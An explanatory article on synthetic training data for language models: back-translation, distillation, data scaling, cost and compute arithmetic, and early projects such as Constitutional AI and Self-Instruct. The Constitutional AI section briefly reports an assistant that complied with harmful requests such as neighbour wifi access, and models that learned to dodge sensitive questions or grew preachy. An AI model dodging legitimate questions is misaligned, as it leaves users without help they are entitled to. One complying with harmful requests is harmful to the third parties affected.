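# Synthetic training data and resource constraints: why smaller labs took it up early and what it does to models

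## What synthetic training data is

Synthetic training data is text, labels or ratings that an AI model produces and developers use to train a model, usually a different one. For example, a language model might write a million practice questions with answers, or judge which of two replies is better, and the next model learns from the result. Researchers call the model that produces the data the generator and the model that learns from it the student. Real data is text that people wrote, mostly collected from the web.

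The phrase also has an older use. Hospitals, banks and software testers generate artificial patient records, transactions or photographs so that they can share a dataset without exposing anyone's details, or test a program before the real records arrive. They judge this data by how closely it matches the particular dataset it imitates. Language-model developers instead want synthetic text to make the model trained on it more capable, and it can do that even if it looks quite unlike anything on the web.

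Universities and small companies took up the practice early. Alpaca, one of the first sets of chat-style training examples, came from Stanford in 2023. Researchers disagree about why small groups moved first and about what the practice does to models. Some think synthetic text is better material to learn from. Others warn of model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity when successive generations of models train on model output.

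### What each stage of training consumes

Developers build a language model in stages, and the largest by far is pretraining. The model reads a passage and at each point predicts the next token, a unit of text of roughly three quarters of an English word. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The passage itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Pretraining needs a great deal of text. The largest known training sets hold about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI. People wrote that text as web pages, books and computer code, mostly without expecting it to be used this way.

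Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, heavy in mathematics, code and worked explanations. Curators used to select this data from textbooks, reference works and code repositories, but models now write part of it.

After these stages, a model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers to imitate and preference data, which records which of two answers is better. Until recently, only people could supply either. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that models of the GPT-3.5 generation were too unreliable to write or grade such data, and that this changed with models as strong as GPT-4. The datasets have since grown much larger. Alpaca has 52,000 prompts and on the order of 10 million tokens. Tülu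 3, a later open collection, has about 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a set of long worked reasoning, has about 10 billion.

Some post-training now starts from very little human material. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program grades the attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that tens of millions of tokens of human problems and answers led to trillions of tokens of model-written attempts for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

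### Back-translation

The idea of synthetic training data is older than chatbots. Translation programs learn from parallel text, which pairs sentences in one language with human translations in another. These pairs are scarce, while text in a single language is abundant. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) had 4.2 million English–German sentence pairs and 160 million German sentences without English translations.

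They first fed the program German sentences with a blank where the English should be. This helped slightly, but if the blanks became too common the network lost its dependence on the source sentence. Their better method, back-translation, goes like this:

1. Train a translator in the reverse direction, German to English, on the human pairs.
2. Run it over plain German sentences, so that each one gets a machine-made English partner. Sennrich and his co-authors did this for 3.6 million sentences, which took about a week on one graphics card.
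3. Mix the invented pairs with the human ones and train the English-to-German translator on both, with no mark to tell them apart.

Training on these pairs raised BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation, by 2.8 to 3.4 points on systems that had scored between 20 and 24. In every synthetic pair, a person wrote the German, which the student learns to produce, and only the input is synthetic. That is probably why the method works even with a poor generator. When the researchers improved the reverse translator from 22.3 to 28.3 BLEU, the final system rose only from 26.0 to 26.6.

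They also ran a control on Turkish, where they had only 320,000 human pairs. Back-translating the English half of those pairs, which added no new human sentences, gained 1.7 points on average, while back-translating fresh English news text gained 2.7. So a good part of the benefit came from giving the student more varied inputs for sentences it already had.

Variety also mattered at larger scale. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), researchers at Facebook AI Research added 24 million synthetic sentence pairs to 5.2 million human ones and compared ways of choosing the generator's words. Taking the most probable translation raised the average score from 31.0 to 31.8. Drawing words at random in proportion to their probability raised it to 33.5, although this sometimes added words with no counterpart in the original. The researchers attributed the difference to the most probable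 translations being too regular, since they were easier for a separate language model to predict than human sentences. Random drawing did not outperform the most probable translations when human pairs were scarce.

### Distillation

Distillation is training a student on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave the technique its name in 2015, in a form that passes on more than the teacher's answers. Suppose a text reads "she poured the" and the next word is "tea". Ordinary training rewards the student for "tea" and nothing else. A teacher might put 50% on "tea", 30% on "coffee" and 15% on "water", and those proportions carry information about which words are near-substitutes. Hinton's method trains the student to match the whole distribution. If q(k) is the teacher's probability for word k and p(k) the student's, the student minimises

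−Σ q(k) · log p(k), summed over every word k in the vocabulary,

at each position in the text. The penalty is heavy wherever the student gives a low probability to a word that the teacher considers likely.

Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush extended this to whole sentences in 2016. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's distribution over all possible output sentences, but there are far too many to sum over. In Lambert's account of the derivation, Kim and Rush replaced that distribution with a single sentence û, which a search procedure finds to be highly probable under the teacher. The loss then becomes −log p(û), which is ordinary next-token training on text the teacher generated.

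Matching a teacher's distributions requires access to its internal probabilities, and often requires both models to split text into the same tokens. Training on the teacher's sentences avoids both requirements, so anyone who can put questions to a strong model and save the replies can distil it. Most people now use "distillation" to mean this method. Unlike in back-translation, the teacher writes the text that the student learns to produce, so the student picks up the teacher's errors along with its skill.

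### How much text a model needs

Back-translation and distillation both began as remedies for particular gaps. The worry that general text itself might run short dates from 2022, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how best to spend a fixed amount of computing. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with

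L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third the penalty for too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), so on a fixed budget a larger model means fewer tokens. The best balance grows both in step: ten times the compute should buy a model about three times larger and about three times as much text.

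The rule is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, which DeepMind built to test the rule, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters that used about the same compute but trained on only 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

The rule minimises loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, so developers now go far past 20 tokens per parameter. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is over ten times the rule's figure for a model of its size.

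### Why reading the same text again stops helping

A developer without enough text can pass over it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what that is worth. Their 8.7-billion-parameter model made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. For longer runs they fitted a decay law: U unique tokens, repeated r extra times, are worth about

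U + U · h · (1 − e^(−r/h)) fresh tokens, with h ≈ 15.

Under that formula, four passes are worth about 3.7 passes over new text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5. The total never exceeds 16, no matter how many passes follow.

Later work suggests a tighter limit for many runs. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained matched pairs of models, one on repeated text and one on fresh text. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four to five passes at budgets up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended up worse, which the 2023 formula does not allow for. With a fixed corpus, larger models tolerated fewer passes. The main set of models was small,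 at most 361 million parameters, so the exact numbers may shift at commercial scale.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that model-written paraphrases of a fixed corpus also level off in value as their number grows. In their fit, repeats lose value as tokens per parameter rise, while Chai and Xiong found the opposite. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference to the fitting method, which turns tiny errors in loss into large errors in the estimated value of a token. Chai and Xiong's direct measurements look more reliable.

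### When human text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?*, a 2022 forecast from Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. That did not happen, and their 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032. The date moved partly because carefully filtered web text had turned out to train models better than hand-picked books and papers, which made the usable stock about five times larger. Muennighoff's results on training repeatedly on the same text increased the effective stock another two to five times.

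The revised estimate starts from about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web. It assumes that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, and that models can train on it several times. This gives an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The forecast depends heavily on how far developers exceed the 20-token rule. If they use five times as many tokens as the rule calls for, the stock lasts until 2027. At a hundred times, it would have run out in 2025.

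By 2025 Epoch AI had softened its conclusion. In *AI in 2030*, it still expected the largest training runs to be able to use all public human text before 2030, but it did not expect a general shortage of data, because images, video and synthetic text could make up the difference. Villalobos told Nature (2025) that he did not think anyone at the large companies was panicking. In the same article, OpenAI listed synthetic data among its sources, alongside public text, private partnerships and paid trainers.

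### What a developer can be short of

A shortage of web text doesn't explain why a small laboratory would want synthetic text. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with one billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, and Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages, holds about 130 trillion. Only the largest developers are close to running out of web text.

Labelled examples are scarcer than plain text. The Turkish translation project had 177 million English sentences but only 320,000 translated pairs. A group that wants to build an assistant faces the same shortage of example answers and rankings, because people are paid to produce them one at a time.

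Good text can be scarce even when raw text is plentiful, because a model learns little from most web pages. Some subjects and languages have few pages of any kind.

Compute connects the other two. By the same rule, a developer with a thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute would do best to train a model of about 2.2 billion parameters on about 44 billion tokens, which is one in every three thousand tokens in Common Crawl. With so few tokens, the choice of which to use matters a great deal, and the developer may do well to use some of its compute to generate better ones. The largest companies do this too. Guesses quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* put data generation at around 20% of their compute.

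## Why a small budget favours synthetic data

A laboratory building a language model pays for labels, good text and compute. According to the scarcity view, small groups turned to synthetic data because it let them replace inputs they could not afford with an affordable one. Economists have studied this kind of substitution for almost a century, and their theory also shows where it should fail.

### Induced innovation

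The general idea is called induced innovation. John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", and that the inventions will save on whichever input has become more expensive. The historian John Habakkuk applied this to the nineteenth century. Workers were scarcer and more expensive in the United States than in Britain, so American factory owners had more to gain from replacing them with machines and, in his account, mechanised faster. *Directed Technological Change* (Acemoglu, 2016) cites more recent research linking energy prices to the direction of innovation in air conditioning and to energy-saving inventions more broadly.

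Scarcity does not always have this effect. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2009), Acemoglu argues that the effect depends on whether better technology lowers or raises the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker. A machine that takes over a worker's task lowers it, so scarce labour encourages that kind of technology. A better hand tool raises it, so scarce labour discourages that kind, because there are fewer workers to use it. Most standard models of economic growth assume the second case.

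Once a model can judge answers, each additional human judgement is worth less, so a developer who finds human judgements expensive has good reason to use the model's instead. The effect on compute is less clear. Generating text uses compute, which small laboratories often lack, so synthetic data saves compute only if it reduces training compute by more than generation uses.

*Directed technical change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that influence inventors. High prices encourage them to save scarce inputs, and large markets encourage them to develop what many buyers can use. The models that now generate cheap labels came mostly from companies with a large market for chatbots and coding tools. Induced innovation can therefore explain why a small laboratory would adopt a generator, but not why the generator existed.

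### What labels cost

Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. The same judgement from a leading model costs less than $0.01. A group with $500 can therefore buy more than 50,000 labels from a model but at most 500 from people. Collecting 50,000 human labels would cost $50,000 to $500,000 or more.

The cost difference grows with each attempt at a dataset, and a research group rarely gets it right the first time. Ten attempts at 50,000 labels each cost at least half a million dollars with human labellers and under $5,000 with a model. Lambert writes that the low price let people who had been priced out experiment with preference training.

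In *Synthetic data*, a 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert wrote that open-source projects were spending about $10 on a set of example instructions and answers, while the largest companies would spend more than $10 million on compute to generate theirs. Both sums are rough and both are for model-written data, but the companies were generating it on the scale of pretraining. According to Lambert, the companies needed more data than people could supply, while the open projects could not afford human data, which cost thousands of times more than model-written data at the same scale.

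However, cheap labels from a model contain different errors from expensive human ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model preference data has low noise and high bias. People disagree and make careless mistakes, but those errors tend to average out. A model's errors don't, because it makes the same mistake consistently.

To see why a small budget favours the model, suppose that 60% of users prefer short answers to long ones, and a developer wants to estimate that figure from labels. People cost $1 a label and report their own taste. The model costs one cent a label but picks short answers too often, 65% of the time.

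- With $50, the developer can buy 50 human labels, and the estimate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. The same money buys 5,000 model labels, which will be off by about 5 points.
- With $5,000, the human estimate is typically off by less than 1 point. The model's is still off by 5, because more labels do nothing about its bias.

The two are about equal at $100. A real dataset covers thousands of such questions, so human feedback presumably becomes the better purchase only at a far higher budget. This fits Lambert's advice that newcomers try AI feedback first, and his view that larger operations will probably add human feedback later. It also fits his observation that leading companies still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

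When the post-training data consists of example answers rather than preferences, synthetic data is now usually both cheaper and better than human-written data. Lambert judges that strong models write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

### Buying text and generating it

Small laboratories can download web text for free, but the best-edited writing often needs a licence. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026), a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimates that social media and forums could license 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and publishers of news, books and academic work another 0.1 to 1 trillion. Medical and legal collections are much smaller.

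Tramel also estimates that generating a billion tokens costs $14 to $35 with a 3-billion-parameter model running on H100s, NVIDIA's standard data-centre chip from 2024. At that rate, a trillion tokens, his upper figure for all the publishers together, would cost $14,000 to $35,000.

Measured costs are higher. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, made FinePhrase, 486 billion tokens of rephrased web pages. The job took about 14,700 H100-hours with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator. At Tramel's assumed rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour, this comes to $37,000 to $44,000, or $75 to $91 per billion tokens. That is two to six times his estimate, even though the generator was smaller. The total is still within reach of a university grant.

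The choice of generator affects the cost more than the exact hourly rate does. An earlier dataset, REWIRE, used a 70-billion-parameter model. Niklaus and colleagues estimate that generating its 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 H100-hours, or roughly $1 million at the same rental price. In their own tests, generators above 1 billion parameters added little for most kinds of rewriting. Their experimental datasets, each of about 10 billion tokens, took from 8 GPU-days to more than 15 GPU-months to generate.

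Generated text can only partly replace licensed text. A rephrased web page contains the facts of the original page, plus whatever the generator adds from its own training. A lab that needs the contents of a medical archive cannot get them by rewriting web pages.

### Counting the compute

The compute argument is that better text lets a student reach the same standard in fewer tokens. To see whether it saves anything overall, Tramel adds the cost of generation to the cost of training:

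total FLOP = 6 × P × D + 2 × G × S

The first term is the compute needed to train a student with P parameters on D tokens. G is the number of parameters in the generator, and S is the number of tokens it generates.

To predict a token, a model uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training takes about 6, because it also uses about 4 to work backwards from the error and find how each parameter should change. Generating a token requires only the prediction, so it takes about a third as much computation as training a model of the same size on that token.

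Tramel's worked example uses BeyondWeb, a rephrasing method from DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for other developers. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 180 billion tokens from RedPajama, an open web dataset with little filtering. A second model of the same size, trained on BeyondWeb data, matched the first model's average benchmark score after 23.2 billion tokens.

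Training on web text alone takes 6 × 8 billion parameters × 180 billion tokens = 8.64 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training on the synthetic data takes 1.11 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a generator with 8 billion parameters writes all 23.2 billion tokens, that adds 0.37 × 10²¹, for a total of 1.48 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 17% of the compute for web text alone. With a generator of 3 billion parameters, the total falls to about 14%, provided its text is just as good. Maini and colleagues found it only slightly worse in a smaller test.

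### Testing the arithmetic

Tramel's table overstates the cost of generation here because it assumes that the generator writes every token. Its token counts match the paper, but Maini and colleagues describe their training mixtures as 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic. On that basis the generator writes only 9.3 billion tokens, and the total falls to 15%.

Other omissions would raise the estimate. A generator that rephrases a document must also read it, which takes about as much compute per token as writing. Developers also discard some of the output. And a FLOP spent on generation can take more chip time than a FLOP spent on training, because generating text one token at a time often leaves the chip idle while data moves from memory. The FinePhrase job ran at about 9,200 tokens per second on each chip. If the sources were as long as the rewrites, reading and writing together used about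 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, around 6% of an H100's peak. Large training runs usually reach several times that share.

| What the sum includes | Total FLOP | Share of web-only cost |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only, 180 billion tokens | 8.64 × 10²¹ | 100% |
| Tramel's case: all 23.2 billion tokens generated, writing only | 1.48 × 10²¹ | 17% |
| 40% of tokens generated, writing only | 1.26 × 10²¹ | 15% |
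| All generated, reading and writing | 1.86 × 10²¹ | 21% |
| All generated, reading and writing, half the output rejected | 2.60 × 10²¹ | 30% |
| All generated, reading and writing, each generation FLOP counted five times for slower hardware use | 4.83 × 10²¹ | 56% |

The saving survives every one of these corrections, though the last reduces it to less than half.

The compute that synthetic data saves on one student model is far less than the compute used to train the generator. Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta, trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025). For the 8-billion-parameter version, that is 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 83 times the compute used to train the web-only student. At a saving of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per student, a developer would have to train about a hundred such students to make up for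 it. Small laboratories don't have to train the generator themselves, because Meta has already done so and anyone can download the model. Some critics call the saving borrowed for this reason.

The choice of baseline may matter more than any missing term. RedPajama is lightly filtered, while BeyondWeb rewrites carefully selected documents from DCLM, a better web dataset. Some of the gain must come from that selection, which a laboratory could do without a generator. The comparison at 8 billion parameters includes no student trained only on well-filtered web text. The closest substitute is Nemotron-Synth, a rival synthetic dataset, over which BeyondWeb's advantage in tokens is 2.7 times, compared with 7.7 times over RedPajama. If its advantage over good web text were also 2.7 times, and the generator read and wrote every token, the total cost would be about 62% of the cost of training on web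 text alone.

Models with equal benchmark scores can still differ in ability. The target score in this comparison is an average over 14 benchmarks, most of which use short questions with a fixed set of answers. Synthetic rewrites often take the form of questions and answers, so they may improve a model's benchmark scores more than its handling of other text. Niklaus and colleagues found that training on pages rewritten as tables greatly improved reading comprehension but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66.

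Developers also don't always want to stop early, since many now train small models far past the 20-token rule. If the student will train on 180 billion tokens either way, replacing web tokens with generated ones saves no training compute and adds the compute needed to generate them. When the student and generator are the same size, writing the tokens adds up to a third to the training compute, or up to two thirds if processing the generator's input is included. The developer gets a better model, which may well be worth the extra money.

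DatologyAI has a commercial interest in these results. The paper describes the company's data-curation platform as its product, and DatologyAI's post about BeyondWeb invites companies that want to train models "faster, better, or smaller" to get in touch. Tramel's employer sells the chips used to generate synthetic data. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but DatologyAI measured the 7.7-fold advantage itself, against a weak baseline, so a small laboratory should expect less.

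### The smallest students gain least

The formula has an awkward consequence for the scarcity view. Suppose synthetic data lets a student reach the same standard with s times fewer tokens, and a share f of those tokens is synthetic. Counting both reading and writing, the method saves compute only if

s > 1 + (2/3) × f × G/P.

G/P is the size of the generator relative to the student. If both have 8 billion parameters and 40% of the text is synthetic, the data has to be about 1.3 times as efficient. With the same generator, it has to be 3.1 times as efficient for a student of 1 billion parameters and 22 times as efficient for a student of 100 million. The smaller the student, the more efficient the data has to be to make up for the compute used to generate it.

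Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained student models on mixtures of filtered web pages and rewrites by SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, varying the synthetic share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They counted the compute for reading and writing the rewrites toward each student's budget, then fitted a formula for the loss to find the best synthetic share at each budget.

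For general web text, the best synthetic share was under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a budget that suits a student of about 160 million parameters under the 20-token rule. It rose to 32% at 10²² FLOP. A larger student uses so much compute that a small generator adds little to the total. The formula came from runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the 32% figure was a forecast. To check it, four students were then trained at the larger budget, with synthetic shares of 0, 32%, 50% and 100%. The one at 32% had the lowest loss, within 1.1% of the prediction.

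The pattern depends on the subject. For mathematics and code, the best share reached 100% at budgets well below 10²² FLOP. Roberts and colleagues think this is because SmolLM2 had trained on better mathematics and code than the students' web pages contained. Rewriting still helped when the web text came from DCLM, but less.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also reports a heavy overhead for small students, using a pipeline that trains its generator by reinforcement learning. The whole process took 5.0 times as much compute as training on repeated passes over the original text for a student of 400 million parameters, and 2.6 times as much for a student of 1.1 billion. Most of the extra compute went on longer pretraining, but training and running the generator took more than the whole baseline run at 400 million parameters, and about half as much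 as the baseline at 1.1 billion. The paper's justification is that further passes over a small corpus soon stop helping, however much compute is available.

So a laboratory that has to generate its own data for one tiny student should generate very little of it. Synthetic data can still save small groups compute if they reuse it or if someone else has already generated it. Roberts and colleagues count all the compute used for generation against each student, but a group that trains twenty students on one dataset uses only a twentieth of that compute per student. Hugging Face released FinePhrase for anyone to download, and a laboratory that uses it spends no compute on generation, so any gain in efficiency is a saving, even for the smallest student.

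### The falling price of generated tokens

Generated text has also become much cheaper. Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores measured, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, though the steepest falls were recent, so they may not last. Other methods give lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 24.5-fold a year for one set of competition mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold for a harder one.

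Providers have kept cutting prices. In summer 2026, OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model at the time, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports. Suppose a judge reads 1,200 tokens, enough for a question and two medium-length answers, and replies with a single letter. The input for 50,000 judgements would have cost $60 before the cut and $12 after it. At that price, the cost of labels no longer limits even a small laboratory, whose main expense is the time its researchers spend writing prompts and checking the output.

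These rates apply to a fixed level of ability. In 2023 Lambert advised developers to always generate data with the best model available, and those who do so keep paying the newest model's price. Rephrasing is less demanding, so developers who rephrase web pages benefit more from falling prices.

For that kind of work, Tramel expects costs to drop about tenfold with each generation of chips. He estimates that a billion tokens from a 3-billion-parameter generator cost $14 to $35 on 2024 hardware, $0.75 to $3.70 on 2026 hardware, and $0.08 to $0.40 in 2028. These estimates assume that renting a chip costs the same in each generation. The 2024 estimate is probably optimistic, given the measured cost of FinePhrase.

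Falling prices strengthen the case for using synthetic data to replace human labels more than the case for using it to save compute. Lambert notes that the cost of human labour stays roughly constant, so each fall in token prices widens the gap between the price of a human label and a model's. Cheaper chips, however, also make training on web text cheaper. If the price of a FLOP halves, the generation and training costs in Tramel's calculation both halve, and the break-even point for a small student stays where it was. It moves only if generation becomes cheaper faster than training does, which could happen because smaller generators have become good enough for rephrasing. Part of the fall in generation cost that Tramel projects also comes from storing the generator's numbers in four bits instead of eight, which is easier to do when running a model than when training one.

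## How the first low-budget projects made their data

Between December 2022 and September 2023, several research groups worked out how to make post-training data with a language model instead of paid workers. Two university teams each spent under $1,000 on the data and training run combined. Other groups worked at companies that could have paid for human labels, including Anthropic, which had already collected more than 100,000.

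### Constitutional AI

In 2022, developers usually made an assistant less harmful by paying people to compare tens of thousands of pairs of answers. They used the comparisons to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then used reinforcement learning to move the assistant toward higher-scoring answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept this procedure but replaced the human labels for harm with a model's judgements, guided by 16 short written principles that they called a constitution.

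Anthropic began with an assistant that had learned from human feedback only to be helpful, so it went along with many harmful requests. The first stage had five steps:

1. Give the assistant a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, and keep what it writes.
2. Show the assistant its own answer with a principle drawn at random, and ask it to point out what is harmful.
3. Ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful parts.
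4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new principles, until there are four rewrites.
5. Train a fresh pretrained model on all the rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app for it. The assistant then critiques its answer, noting that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and rewrites it to advise against the idea. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote another 140,335. The stage produced about 730,000 rewrites, or about four for each prompt.

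The second stage made preference data. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt. The researchers then gave another model the conversation, a principle and both answers as a multiple-choice question, and it picked the less harmful answer. They recorded the probability it gave to each option, so the data reflected how close each choice was. This gave 182,831 comparisons for harm. They mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

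Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better reply, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. They found the models trained on AI feedback clearly less harmful than those trained on human harm labels, and about as helpful. The first stage alone produced a model that was less harmful than the helpful-only assistant but more harmful than the one trained on human harm labels, and less helpful than both.

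The test was somewhat unfair to the human labels. When Anthropic collected them, it asked workers to choose the safer answer, and models trained on those labels learned to dodge sensitive questions. For the final test, it told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that dodged. Workers marked the older model down for behaviour that its training labels had probably rewarded.

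Bai and colleagues avoided human labels partly because correcting the old ones would have meant collecting them again, whereas a developer using a constitution can change the training goal by editing a sentence. They also wanted an assistant that explains its refusals, and goals that an outsider can read, since nobody can infer them from tens of thousands of labels. Their broadest reason was that AI systems may exceed human ability at some tasks, and people will then need other AI systems to help supervise them. They hardly mention saving money, except as part of a general hope that AI supervision would be more efficient.

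The method's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and the largest models did almost as well when they rewrote an answer without writing a critique first. If reinforcement learning went on too long, the assistant became preachy and padded its replies with stock comforting phrases. The judge became overconfident when it reasoned step by step before choosing. The researchers had to limit its probabilities to 40–60% because the assistant otherwise learned to give extreme answers.

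### Self-Instruct

Unlike Anthropic, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started *Self-Instruct* with a model that didn't already follow instructions, the largest version of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no post-training. Given a task, it usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. The researchers wanted to see whether it could write its own training examples.

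The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked example, to form a starting pool. A program then ran GPT-3 in a loop. One of the tasks it invented went through like this:

1. The program draws eight instructions from the pool, usually six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier. It puts them in a numbered list of tasks and leaves the ninth blank. GPT-3 continues the list, and one of its additions is "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels."
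2. A second prompt shows GPT-3 31 tasks, marked as classification or not, and asks about the new one. Lengths and vowel counts are not a short list of fixed labels, so this is not classification.
3. A third prompt shows several finished tasks and then the new instruction. GPT-3 makes up an input, the word "hello", and answers that it has a length of 5 and 2 vowels.
4. The program compares the instruction with every other one in the pool using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share in the same order. It rejects anything that scores 0.7 or more. If the pool already held the same request with "consonants" in place of "vowels", the two would share 11 of their 12 words and score about 0.92, and the new one would be out.
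5. The instruction joins the pool, where later prompts can use it as an example.

For classification tasks, the program had GPT-3 choose the label first and then write an example to fit. Otherwise, when GPT-3 invented sentences for a grammar checker, it nearly always wrote grammatical ones. Further filters removed duplicates, unusually long or short instructions, answers that merely repeated the input, and instructions about images or graphs, which a text model can't handle.

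The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples for about $600. OpenAI then charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3, a hundred times the input price of the far stronger GPT-5.6 Luna after its 2026 price cut. The $600 bought roughly 30 million tokens, but the finished dataset holds only about 4 million. Most of the rest presumably went on the examples repeated in each prompt.

One of the researchers checked 200 examples by hand. The instruction made sense in 92% of them, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the answer was acceptable in 58%. All three were right in only 54%. One faulty task lists the numbers that several job candidates gave in an interview and asks who has the highest salary, although the numbers have nothing to do with salaries. GPT-3's answer is "Highest salary". The task passed the filters because they checked only wording and format.

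Training GPT-3 on this data cost another $338. On 119 research tasks it had not seen, its average ROUGE-L score against the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written examples, scored 40.8. On 252 everyday tasks that Wang and colleagues wrote and graded themselves, the fine-tuned GPT-3 gave acceptable answers 5 percentage points less often than InstructGPT.

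GPT-3 probably learned so much from its own half-wrong output because it could already do many of the tasks and mainly had to learn to answer the request and then stop. Even a wrong answer in the right format teaches that. Accuracy still mattered, and after 16,000 instructions better answers helped more than additional ones. The gains from adding more had almost levelled off by then, but the result improved by 10% when the researchers kept the same tasks and had a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrite the answers.

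### Unnatural Instructions

In the same month, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) used even less human writing in *Unnatural Instructions*. They took 15 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing research collection, showed them three at a time to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions, and asked it to write a fourth. The model chose words partly at random when writing tasks, to add variety, and chose the most probable words when answering them, to improve accuracy. Simple filters removed malformed and duplicate examples, leaving 68,478.

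The generator then wrote two less formal versions of each instruction, which brought the total to 240,670 examples. The researchers estimated that the expanded set cost about 1 cent per example, or roughly $2,400 in all, compared with 50 cents or more for a human-written example. Of 200 examples they checked, 113 (56.5%) were fully correct, close to the figure for Self-Instruct even though this project used a better generator.

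Their main test compared two copies of an 11-billion-parameter model, one trained on 64,000 synthetic examples and the other on 64,000 from the human-made collection. On that collection's own test tasks, the model trained on human data scored higher, 54.0 to 51.9. On LMentry, a test of simple language skills, the model trained on synthetic data scored higher, 42.0 to 34.6, and training on the full set with the rewordings raised its score to 50.7. The rewordings probably helped by breaking the model's dependence on the one fixed format that all the human examples followed. A rival model trained on 14 million examples from existing human-made datasets still scored higher, at 52.2.

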